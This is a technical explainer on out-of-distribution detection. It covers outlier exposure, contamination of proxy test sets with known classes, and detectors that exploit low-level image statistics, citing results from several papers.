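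Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real outliers with Lee and colleagues' generated ones, this time using a single network for all test sets. Generated outliers raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%. For CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3% with generated outliers, then to 77.9% with real ones. Lee and colleagues' finding that generated outliers worked better than SVHN is therefore probably due in large part to SVHN's narrow range of images.

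MSP does not make full use of the training because it depends only on the largest probability, while the penalty acts on all of them. Scoring each input by H(U; p) instead raised the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC against Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%.

Outlier exposure also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. In a test where half the inputs were OOD and every prediction on them counted as wrong, the typical gap between the two fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10.

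### What makes an auxiliary dataset useful

The variety of the outlier dataset matters more than its size. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of CIFAR-100's classes. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random scores would get about 17% in their tests. The classifier reached 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes hardly helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing when CIFAR-10's ten classes served as the outliers. But 50,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images worked about as well as the full collection.

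The exact source mattered less. For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

Training on outliers helps less with other unfamiliar inputs when the outliers are too easy to recognise. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Their text classifiers did much better after they preprocessed the outliers to be more like the training text. Without this preprocessing, a classifier could achieve a low loss by relying on superficial cues that are little help in recognising other unfamiliar text.

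### What such training can learn

The mathematics of the loss helps explain both the gains and the failures. Suppose a network sees equal numbers of ID images and outliers, and outputs a probability d that an image is ID. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the two datasets at image x, meaning how common such images are in each. The expected cross-entropy at x is proportional to

−p_in(x) log d − p_out(x) log(1 − d)

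Its derivative is zero when p_in/d = p_out/(1 − d), so the best possible output is

d = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

An image with densities of 0.001 and 0.00001 therefore gets 0.001/0.00101, or 99% "in", even though it may be rare in both datasets. The output depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so an image a hundred times as common in each dataset would get the same output.

Outlier exposure leads to the same ratio. At each image, its loss averages two targets, the true class probabilities P(c | x) and the uniform distribution, weighted by p_in and λp_out. The best output for class c is

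p_c = r × P(c | x) + (1 − r)/K, where r = p_in / (p_in + λp_out)

With λ at 1, r equals d. If the image above also looks clearly like a ship, the ideal ten-class classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.99 + 0.01/10, or 99.1%. This output minimizes the loss, but MSP still accepts the image even though images like it are rare in the training data.

The formula also shows how MSP mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity, which Prior Networks were designed to separate. An image that clearly resembles a dog but has an r of 0.44 gets an MSP of 50%, the same as a familiar image that could equally be a cat or a dog.

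The best outputs under other losses also depend on r. If the classifier has an extra class for outliers, the best probability for that class is 1 − r. Energy-based fine-tuning uses the energy of an image, −log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)], which is low when the logits are high. The loss adds a squared penalty when an ID image's energy is above a limit m_in or an outlier's is below a higher limit m_out. If the two penalties have equal weights, the best energy is r × m_in + (1 − r) × m_out, where r is calculated with λ = 1. Since the best outputs all contain the same ratio, differences between these methods must come from how real networks learn from limited data, or from the detection score.

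Where neither dataset has any examples, both densities are zero and the ratio is undefined. The loss doesn't constrain the network's output there, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Varied outliers help because they leave fewer such regions. Ideally, they would cover all possible images evenly, so that p_out was constant and r depended only on p_in. But images sampled evenly from all possible pixel values would look like static, which is too easy to tell from photographs.

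The ratio may also explain why the Places365 classifier gained so little on new scenes. A photograph of an unlisted kind of room probably closely resembles more images in Places365 than in ImageNet-22K, whose classes are mostly objects, so r is high. ID images in the auxiliary data cause the opposite error by lowering r for familiar inputs.

### When the outliers come from the same source

A network can often separate two datasets by resolution or compression alone, but this is harder when both come from the same source. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, then tested on wildlife photographs, scenes and textures from other datasets. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.78%, but its FPR95 was 69.17%, meaning it accepted more than two thirds of the unfamiliar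 images. The experiment did not include a classifier trained without outliers, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the outliers helped.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that did have such a baseline. It used 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800, a varied set of real photographs, as outliers. Outlier exposure made almost no difference. It lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 52.6% on near-OOD sets and from 35.4% to 35.2% on far-OOD sets, where AUROC fell from 90.1% to 88.2%.

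Wan and colleagues also trained CIFAR classifiers with the 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. The table gives FPR95 in percent after outlier exposure:

| Test set | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 36.7 | 61.3 |
| MNIST | 24.7 | 53.3 |
| SVHN | 1.3 | 51.8 |
| Textures | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Places365 | 14.5 | 58.3 |

For CIFAR-10, training on outliers helped on both groups of test sets. Compared with MSP without outliers, outlier exposure lowered the average from 48.2% to 19.8% on the first two sets and from 31.7% to 13.1% on the other four. For CIFAR-100, the average on the first two sets also fell, from 54.8% to 30.7%, but that figure combines near-perfect detection of Tiny ImageNet with 61.3% on CIFAR-10. On the other four sets, the average fell only from 58.7% to 54.8%.

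The training outliers share no classes with the Tiny ImageNet test images, but both come from ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 network evidently learned something specific to ImageNet.

The choice of network also matters. Wan and colleagues got these results with ResNet-18, a small standard image network. With the same kind of training, a different design, WideResNet, had a CIFAR-100 average of 36.3% on the last four test sets, compared with 54.8% for ResNet-18. Poor transfer therefore depends on how a particular network extrapolates from the outlier data, as well as on the data themselves.

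### A classifier with a narrow subject

Outliers transferred much better to a classifier for apple leaves. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained ResNet-18 to sort photographs of leaves into healthy ones and four diseases. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet-1K that ImageNet classifiers tend to misidentify with high confidence. Shah then tested on cars, textures and flowers. The figures are AUROC in percent:

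| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with MSP | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra outlier class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

(Elsewhere Shah gives the first flower result as 58%, roughly what 41.5% becomes if the score is reversed. Outlier exposure is better than either figure.)

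All three methods that used outliers improved on every test set. However, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 84.7% on flowers, compared with 21.2% for energy-based fine-tuning. Part of outlier exposure's improvement in AUROC did not depend on outliers, since replacing softmax with separate outputs raised AUROC on flowers by nearly as much.

The extra class's near-perfect result in Shah's comparison is surprising, because Lee and colleagues' extra class failed completely on new photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues found this design less competitive even with varied outliers. Shah's comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra class. The network with the extra class started from ImageNet weights and used separate outputs, whereas outlier exposure fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a lower learning rate. Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it assumes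 labelled outliers are available from the start.

The narrow subject probably made the task easier. Apple leaves look alike, and almost any object in ImageNet-O looks different from them, so a boundary around the leaves also excludes cars and flowers. Shah lists other crops among the inputs an orchard system would receive, but the tests include none. A pear leaf would be a harder case, because it may well look more like the apple leaves than like anything in ImageNet-O.

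### More outliers, in text

In text experiments, training on a few outliers can be enough to detect some unfamiliar inputs, but training on many can make others harder to detect. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector for language models that summarise or translate. The detector measures how far an input's internal representation is from typical ID representations. When auxiliary outlier text is available, training makes this distance small for ID text and large for the outliers. The loss is again a cross-entropy between the two groups, so its best solution depends on the density ratio.

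For a model that summarises BBC news, the outliers came from a general collection of web text. Training with 10,000 of them lowered the detector's average FPR95 over four test sets from 4.67% to 0.11%. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the hardest of the four, it fell from 12.88% to 0.05%. For Reddit posts and chat dialogues, eight outliers were enough for nearly perfect detection. The version trained without outliers also relied on auxiliary text, which Hofmann and colleagues used to choose its settings.

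Translation from English to French gave mixed results. With 100,000 outliers from web pages, FPR95 changed as follows, in percent:

| Test text | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1 | 11.6 |
| Subtitles | 66.4 | 29.3 |
| Medical | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Legal | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Average of all eight test sets | 75.3 | 49.4 |

The average improved by 26 points, but the result on medical text worsened by 18. This decline may have occurred because medical and legal documents resemble the translation data more than they resemble the web pages. Their density ratio would then be high, and training on the web pages would make the classifier more likely to treat them as in-distribution.

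### Mining and mixing outliers

Several methods try to improve transfer by changing the outliers. One of these, mining, gives more weight to outliers that the network finds hard to tell from ID data. This raises p_out in the ratio near the training classes and lowers it elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a simple version, which improved detection of the hardest outliers but slightly weakened detection of noise.

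Mixing blends an ID image with an outlier pixel by pixel and blends their targets in the same proportion. With ten classes, a blend of 60% dog photograph and 40% outlier has a target of 64% for "dog", which is the dog's 60% plus a tenth of the remaining 40%. This is meant to fill the gap between the two datasets with images of intermediate uncertainty. A related method, DivOE, makes outliers more varied by applying small calculated changes.

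Shen, Fang and colleagues compared these methods, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-21K-P, a larger version of ImageNet without its rarest classes, as outliers for ImageNet-1K. The figures are average FPR95 in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 52.2 | 75.2 |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Plain outlier exposure | 13.8 | 61.9 |
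| Mining (POEM) | 17.8 | 67.8 |
| Mixing (MixOE) | 13.6 | 70.1 |
| Altered outliers (DivOE) | 11.7 | 60.1 |
| Separate subspaces (RecOE) | 4.4 | 36.3 |

On ImageNet-1K, mining and mixing did worse than plain outlier exposure, and DivOE did only slightly better. All of them did worse than Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc detector that compares an image's internal features with those of the training data. It is also unclear whether the outliers caused plain outlier exposure's gain over MSP, because fine-tuning raised the classifier's accuracy from 68.7% to 75.9%, and a more accurate classifier might have detected more unfamiliar images without any outliers.

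Shen, Fang and colleagues' own method, RecOE, changes the loss instead of the outliers. It trains the network to place ID features close to one low-dimensional subspace and outlier features close to another, then scores an image by which subspace fits it better. It was by far the best method in this comparison. But in the test with ImageNet as the only source, it improved FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6% and worsened AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. Its advantage may therefore depend on the outlier data too.

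Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DAL, which searches for worst-case variations of the outliers. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, DAL improved detection of SVHN images, lowering FPR95 from 51.8% to 12.4%, but worsened detection of MNIST images, raising FPR95 from 53.3% to 65.3%.

### Are uniform targets too soft?

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the uniform target. Outlier exposure trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every outlier. This discards information about which classes the outlier resembles, such as the fact that a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. They call this "over-softening".

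Their remedy divides the network's logits for an outlier by a temperature T and uses the resulting probabilities as the training target. Suppose the logit for "truck" is 6 higher than each of the other nine, which gives "truck" a probability of 98%. If T is 2, the gap shrinks to 3 and the target for "truck" is 69%. This makes the network less confident but keeps the classes in the same order. The network learns T during training, and an additional term pushes the softened probabilities towards uniform.

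The theoretical argument for this is weak. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the average MSPs of ID images and outliers, and argue that too much softening reduces it. But MSP is lowest when the prediction is uniform, so with ID scores held fixed, the uniform target produces the largest possible gap on the training outliers. Any benefit of softer targets must come from better generalisation to other images, which the limit does not cover.

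The experiments show a modest benefit. On ImageNet with 200 classes, FPR95 fell by about two points on both near and far sets. On CIFAR-100's far sets, it fell from 54.8% to 46.1%, but more than three quarters of that improvement came from SVHN alone. Random soft labels, which carry no information about resemblance to the training classes, already lowered it to 50.2%. With WideResNet, which already transferred better, the softened targets improved FPR95 by only 1.3 points. Wan and colleagues expect little advantage when the outliers have nothing in common with the training classes, because the softened targets are then almost uniform anyway.

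### Choosing outliers for the inputs expected

In these experiments, transfer was most reliable when the familiar data were narrow and the outliers varied, as with house numbers, apple leaves and BBC news. It was least reliable when unfamiliar classes were mixed in among many familiar ones, as with new scenes for Places365 or CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-100. Adding outliers alone does not fix this, since 100,000 web texts made the translation detector worse at recognising medical documents.

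Hofmann and colleagues warn that auxiliary data shape the boundary between ID and OOD, and that this boundary may not suit later inputs. A developer who can predict some of those inputs should therefore include similar ones among the outliers. For the orchard classifier, training on photographs of pear and cherry leaves would raise p_out for inputs where training on general photographs leaves it close to zero. The developer would then need leaves from another species to test whether the training transfers.

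## What happens when the proxy dataset contains the classifier's own classes?

If a proxy dataset contains the classifier's own classes, testing on it counts correct classifications as mistakes, and training on it makes the classifier less confident about objects in those classes. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for hay, and Places has a "hayfield" category. A classifier that confidently labels a photo of a hayfield "hay" is right, but the test counts this as a failure to detect an out-of-distribution input.

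*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. It is categorical when a proxy class matches a training class or falls within one, as "hayfield" falls within "hay". It is incidental when the proxy class is new but a picture in it also shows an object from a training class, such as a plane in a photo labelled "sky". Comparing the two lists of classes can reveal categorical contamination, but finding incidental contamination requires looking at the pictures.

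They apply the usual working rule strictly, so an image is ID if it contains a known object, even if the object is only in the background. There is a reason to do this even for a tiny plane in a large sky: a better model may one day recognise the plane, and a test that counts the photo as OOD would then penalise the improvement.

### How common contamination is

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K classifiers. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The table gives the share of the remaining images that showed an ImageNet-1K object:

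| Test set | Contents | ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 categories of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an older ImageNet contest | 26.9% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
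| ImageNet-O | Images that fool an ImageNet classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photos that people had checked | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the largest figures are accurate to within about five percentage points.

Most of these datasets had already been partly filtered. The curators of the Places set chose its 50 categories because they believed ImageNet-1K lacked them, yet "cornfield" matches the class "corn", and pictures labelled "underwater" mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other researchers had removed four patterns from Textures, including "honeycombed", because they matched ImageNet classes, but about 20% of the remaining images showed objects from ImageNet classes, such as zebras under "striped".

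ImageNet-21K is an especially poor source of OOD images for ImageNet-1K because many of its classes overlap in meaning with ImageNet-1K classes that have different names. Its "police dog" images mostly show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class, and its "alley cat" images could belong to any of several ImageNet-1K cat classes. ImageNet-O probably has a further problem because it selects images that a classifier labels with high confidence, and images that contain an ImageNet-1K object are more likely to pass this filter.

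Researchers still use the contaminated sets. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tests ImageNet-1K detectors on the same selections of Places and Textures and calls them "de-duplicated". The November 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues also uses Textures.

### How contamination changes a score

Suppose a share c of the proxy images are contaminated. The detector accepts a share a of those images, and a share f of the images that really are OOD. The test mixes the two:

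measured FPR = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Only f is an error rate. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ID images, a good detector should also accept about 95% of the contaminated images, provided the known objects in them are as easy to see. The table applies the formula to three made-up detectors, with c at 59.5% as in Places:

| Illustrative detector | Contaminated images accepted (a) | True error (f) | Measured FPR |
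|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 58.6% |
| Weak | 60% | 15% | 41.8% |

The weak detector makes three times as many real errors as the strong one but scores almost 17 points better, because it misses many of the known objects. Contamination also lowers AUROC. If contaminated images score like other ID images, each has a 50% chance of ranking above a given ID image, so even a perfect detector would reach only 0.595 × 50% + 0.405 × 100%, or about 70%.

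Contamination therefore usually makes a detector look worse than it is, because it raises the measured FPR whenever the detector accepts a larger share of the contaminated images than of the real OOD images. But a model that fails to recognize familiar objects in cluttered images can look better than it is, because the test counts its rejections of those images as correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare how two networks, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and the older, weaker ResNet-50, handle a test photo of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The flying fox, a kind of bat, is not an ImageNet-1K class, but the orange is. The ViT recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, and the test counted this as an error. ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which the test counted as correct.

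### Real detectors before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues also removed the contaminated images from their samples and measured the detectors again. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent, for a ViT that had first trained on ImageNet-21K:

| Detector | Places, original | Places, cleaned | Species, original | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
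| KL-matching | 64.4 | 43.8 | 69.0 | 38.4 |
| Maximum logit | 50.1 | 28.1 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Energy | 48.9 | 26.8 | 65.2 | 34.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.4 | 53.6 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| ViM | 48.4 | 27.5 | 58.0 | 26.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

The first four methods use only the classifier's outputs. KL-matching, for instance, compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class. The last three also use the network's internal features. Mahalanobis measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

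Every detector improved after cleaning, but by different amounts. On Places, Mahalanobis beat MSP by 1.2 points before cleaning and by 7.9 points afterwards. On Species, KL-matching overtook MSP, but only 172 clean images remained, and the difference between the two detectors was about four images.

The formula can also be solved for a, the share of contaminated images each detector accepted. On Species, a is (66.2 − 0.43 × 40.7)/0.57, or about 85%, for MSP and about 75% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis, the better detector, therefore accepted fewer of the known objects, which helped it slightly. Its lead over MSP still shrank, from 24 points on the clean images to 17 on the original set, because the clean images made up less than half of the test. On Places, Mahalanobis accepted about three percentage points more of the contaminated images than MSP did, which removed most of its advantage.

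About 86% of the Species images that the Mahalanobis detector was marked wrong for accepting contained an object from one of the classifier's own classes. A researcher who studied those errors to improve the detector would mostly have been studying correct decisions.

### A test set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, seven from a collection of food photos, and the rest from other datasets and websites.

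They looked for varied and difficult classes rather than picking at random, and checked each against dictionary definitions, biological taxonomies and Wikipedia. A class had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet-1K class. This ruled out the Sumatran orangutan, because although one of ImageNet's keywords for orangutan is *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species, another is simply "orangutan". The northern elephant seal could count as OOD because it lacks visible ears and so is not a sea lion.

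Next they inspected every image themselves. To help them remember a thousand classes, their software displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image. They discarded an image if any known object was even partly visible, if they weren't sure, or if the OOD object was missing, as in photos of animal tracks. The predictions may also have drawn their attention towards objects that this kind of model recognises. If so, any known objects left in NINCO are more likely to be ones that a ViT fails to recognise.

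The best detector on NINCO was Mahalanobis with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the older, contaminated sets, ViM had been the best detector for this network. Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 27.5%, averaged over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP on the same network. But its results varied widely between classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which the network classified as bagels, but only 3% of silver-haired bats.

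ImageNet-21K contains many of NINCO's classes, so this network had probably been trained on some of the animals that were meant to be unfamiliar. That would be a subtler kind of contamination, since it affects the classifier's earlier training instead of the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the NINCO classes that are in ImageNet-21K with those that are not, and found no substantial difference in how much the earlier training helped.

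They also provide 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black squares, coloured stripes and noise, which a detector should reject. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of its images. Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers in this part of the study. On one ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, which is worrying because a blocked or broken camera can produce such images.

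### Contamination in object detection

Incidental contamination is harder to avoid in object detection, where a model has to find and label every known object in a scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examines the field's standard OOD benchmark, which takes models trained on Pascal VOC (20 everyday classes) or BDD100K (driving scenes) and tests them on photos from COCO and Open Images. The benchmark counts every detection in those photos as wrong, on the assumption that the photos contain no known objects.

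Montoya and colleagues found 106 images of people or parts of people and 142 of dining tables, both Pascal VOC classes, plus four with other known objects. Labels alone were not enough to find them all, because many table photos were labeled for the forks, glasses and food but not for the table. So the team first removed images automatically by label and then went through the rest by hand.

Their new version of the benchmark also contains added images, so its scores cannot be used to measure how much the contamination had mattered. It does fix another problem. Depending on the model and dataset, between 24% and 59% of the photos in the old benchmark produced no detections, and AUROC and FPR95 were calculated without these photos, so a model was not penalized for ignoring a camel in the road. When Montoya and colleagues counted ignored objects as well, they found that most methods correctly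 picked out only about 14% of unknown objects that resembled the training classes, and as few as 3% of those that resembled them least.

### When the "unfamiliar" class is a training class

The most extreme form of categorical contamination is using a training class as the OOD test set. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, came across this while testing a detector on scanned documents. The model had trained on several document types, including memos, but the test treated memos as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

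This kind of detector measures how far a document lies from the training documents. The training documents included memos, so the detector correctly measured memos as close. If memos had been only as close as the held-out documents of the other types, the AUROC would have been about 50%. It was lower because memos were even closer to the bulk of the training data.

Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the model and fitted the detector again. The AUROC for memos rose to 91.1%. Two standard detectors also improved, Mahalanobis from 55.5% to 93.7% and nearest neighbours from 63.4% to 92.4%. With the original model, the AUROC was 93.6% for advertisements, which the model had never been trained on.

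Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Balachandran proposes a check for this kind of leak that takes less. It uses the network's internal features to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data in two ways. One is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both, and the other is an ordinary detector fitted to ID data alone. A class from the training set tends to form a distinct cluster, so the linear classifier separates it almost perfectly, while the detector scores it much like the rest of the ID data. The check therefore reports a leak when the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the best detector's is below 65%.

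To test the check, Balachandran deliberately created 20 leaks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, along with 32 clean cases. The check caught 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats, which the detectors scored as slightly unusual even though cats were in their fitting data. The most convincing evidence comes from 20 of the clean cases, which used the same networks and classes as the leaks but left the class out of the detector's fitting data. The best detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the leak and between 81% and 100% without it.

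There are two reasons for caution. The classifier had still been trained on the class in those 20 "clean" cases, so they show only what happens when a class is new to the detector. And when Balachandran applied the same check to the original memo leak, it flagged the leak in only two of five runs.

Balachandran also ran the check on 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. This was a false alarm caused by a difficult pair, since no CIFAR-10 images had been used to fit that detector. The audit suggests that test images did not leak into the fitting data, but it does not show that the test sets are free of known classes, and at least one of them clearly contains some.

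### CIFAR-10 and its usual proxies

That test set is STL-10, a collection of photos that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and has monkeys instead of frogs. Balachandran treats it as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, but under the usual rule about 90% of its images are ID. A detector that responded only to the object in the picture could score at most about 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%, or 55%. The best detectors in the audit reached 77% and 80% on the two CIFAR-10 networks, so they must have been responding largely to differences in how the photos look.

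CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no class in common. CIFAR-100 has no birds, cats, dogs, frogs, horses, ships or aeroplanes. Its closest match to a CIFAR-10 class is "pickup truck", but the creators of CIFAR-10 excluded pickups from both "automobile" and "truck". Even if pickups count as trucks, they make up only 1% of CIFAR-100. The class lists therefore don't support Balachandran's suggestion that the pair is difficult because CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover CIFAR-10's broad ones.

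The overlap is greater in the other direction, when CIFAR-10 is the proxy for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has classes for sea, cloud, road, plain and forest, which often form the background of CIFAR-10's ships, planes, cars and deer. Under the strict rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues apply to ImageNet, a ship on the open sea would not be OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Most researchers ignore the background and judge each image by its main object.

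Tiny ImageNet overlaps with CIFAR-10 much more clearly. Its 200 classes include golden retrievers, tabby cats, bullfrogs, geese and sports cars. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, lists it among the near-OOD sets with "unseen classes", which is true for CIFAR-10 only after the overlapping images are removed. The first version of OpenOOD removed 1,207 of 10,000 images, about 12%. Without that step, a detector that judged images purely by content could reach an AUROC of about 94% at most. The Prior Network of Malinin and Gales scored 94.6% on Tiny ImageNet, so unless they had filtered the images, a better detector could not have shown its advantage.

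### Known classes among the training outliers

Contamination during training damages the classifier itself. If "dog" is a training class and some of the outliers are dogs, outlier exposure trains the classifier to make confident predictions for some dogs and uncertain ones for others.

Contamination makes even the ideal classifier less confident. As explained in the previous section, this classifier gives a clear picture of a dog a probability of r + (1 − r)/K for "dog", where K is the number of classes and r = p_in/(p_in + λp_out). Suppose that a tenth of the ID images are dogs, as in CIFAR-10, and that a tenth of the outliers are similar dogs. Then p_in and p_out are equal for dog pictures. With λ at 0.5, the usual setting for images, r is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so the ideal classifier is only 70% sure of even the clearest dog. Without contamination, it would be almost 100% sure.

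Accuracy would barely change, because "dog" is still by far the most likely class, but detection would suffer more. Dogs make up 10% of ID images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must accept some dogs, which means it has to drop to about 70% or lower. The detector then accepts any unfamiliar image that scores above that level. If the same number of contaminated images were spread evenly over all ten classes, r would be 0.95 and confidence would fall only to about 96%. Contamination can therefore do more harm when it is concentrated in a few classes than when it is spread thinly over all of them.

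Some of the outlier sets described earlier probably have this problem, including the full 80 Million Tiny Images and the version of ImageNet-21K that Shen, Fang and colleagues used in their ImageNet-1K comparison. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 32% to 53% of the images in four test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, so deleting the thousand ImageNet-1K classes by name would not have been enough. Contamination may be one reason outlier exposure did worse than a good post-hoc detector in the ImageNet-1K comparison.

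### Working with contaminated data

Checking images by hand is feasible for a test set of a few thousand but not for millions of training outliers. An alternative is to accept that the second dataset is mixed and sort its images by content, as *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does. In its version of the CIFAR tests, a dog counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier even if the picture comes from Tiny ImageNet, so a detector is not rewarded for merely recognizing which dataset an image belongs to. This approach only suits applications in which the classifier should handle dogs photographed in a different style.

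They apply the same idea to training. Their method groups labelled ID images and unlabelled outside images by their internal features. If one training class dominates a group, the method gives the unlabelled images in that group the class's label and adds them to the training examples. The remaining outside images serve as outliers. The method needs accurate grouping. If wolves are not a training class but are grouped with dogs, the classifier learns to call wolves dogs, when the outliers were meant to teach it not to.

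*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) introduced WOODS, a method that doesn't require deciding whether each unlabelled image is ID or OOD. It uses the unlabelled images that a deployed classifier would collect anyway, most of which may be ID. WOODS trains the detector to reject as many of these as possible, but the detector may reject only a small share of the labelled ID images, say 5%, and the classifier must stay accurate on those labelled images.

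The contamination formula shows why this can work. The detector again accepts a share c × a + (1 − c) × f of the mixture. The first limit keeps a at 95% or above, so once a has fallen to 95%, the detector can accept fewer images only by lowering f, the true error. Suppose 90% of the mixture is ID. A detector that accepts 95% of the ID images and every OOD image accepts 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 100%, or 95.5% of the mixture. If it learns to reject four fifths of the OOD images, that share falls to 87.5%. Training can aim to lower the share without labels showing which images in the mixture are OOD.

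Outlier exposure has no such limit, so on the same mixture it would lower the classifier's confidence on all the images, including the 90% it should recognise. But WOODS applies its limit only to the labelled ID images. If the familiar objects in the mixture look different from the labelled ones, perhaps because the deployed camera is worse, the detector can reject them without exceeding the limit. The developer of an orchard classifier would therefore need labelled pictures of leaves from the same camera that collects the unlabelled pictures.

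## Can a detector pass the test by reading image statistics instead of content?

Yes, because two real datasets nearly always differ in ways unrelated to their classes, and a detector can score well by responding to those differences without distinguishing known objects from unknown ones. Balachandran's detectors evidently did this when they separated STL-10 from CIFAR-10, even though the two datasets share most of their classes. Removing contaminated images does not help, because images of new classes also contain these cues.

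The cues are low-level statistics, such as smoothness, colour, noise and compression, that a program can measure without recognising any object. They come from how people collect and prepare images. CIFAR-10 pictures show one main object, LSUN pictures show whole rooms and buildings, and SVHN pictures are tight crops around digits. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail, so it smooths a photograph and can leave faint edges between the blocks. Researchers also shrink larger photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10, and the shrinking method leaves its own traces.

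### A resizing fault in two standard test sets

The best-documented case concerns the small versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN. They became two of the most popular test sets for CIFAR classifiers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in the images. To see whether the noise alone gave the images away, they built a detector that involves no neural network. It measures an image's total variation, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

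TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

A row of four pixels with values 10, 12, 11 and 13 has differences of 2, −1 and 2 between neighboring pixels. Its total variation is the sum of their squares, 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A noisy row of 10, 40, 5 and 45 has differences of 30, −35 and 40, so its total variation is 900 + 1,225 + 1,600 = 3,725.

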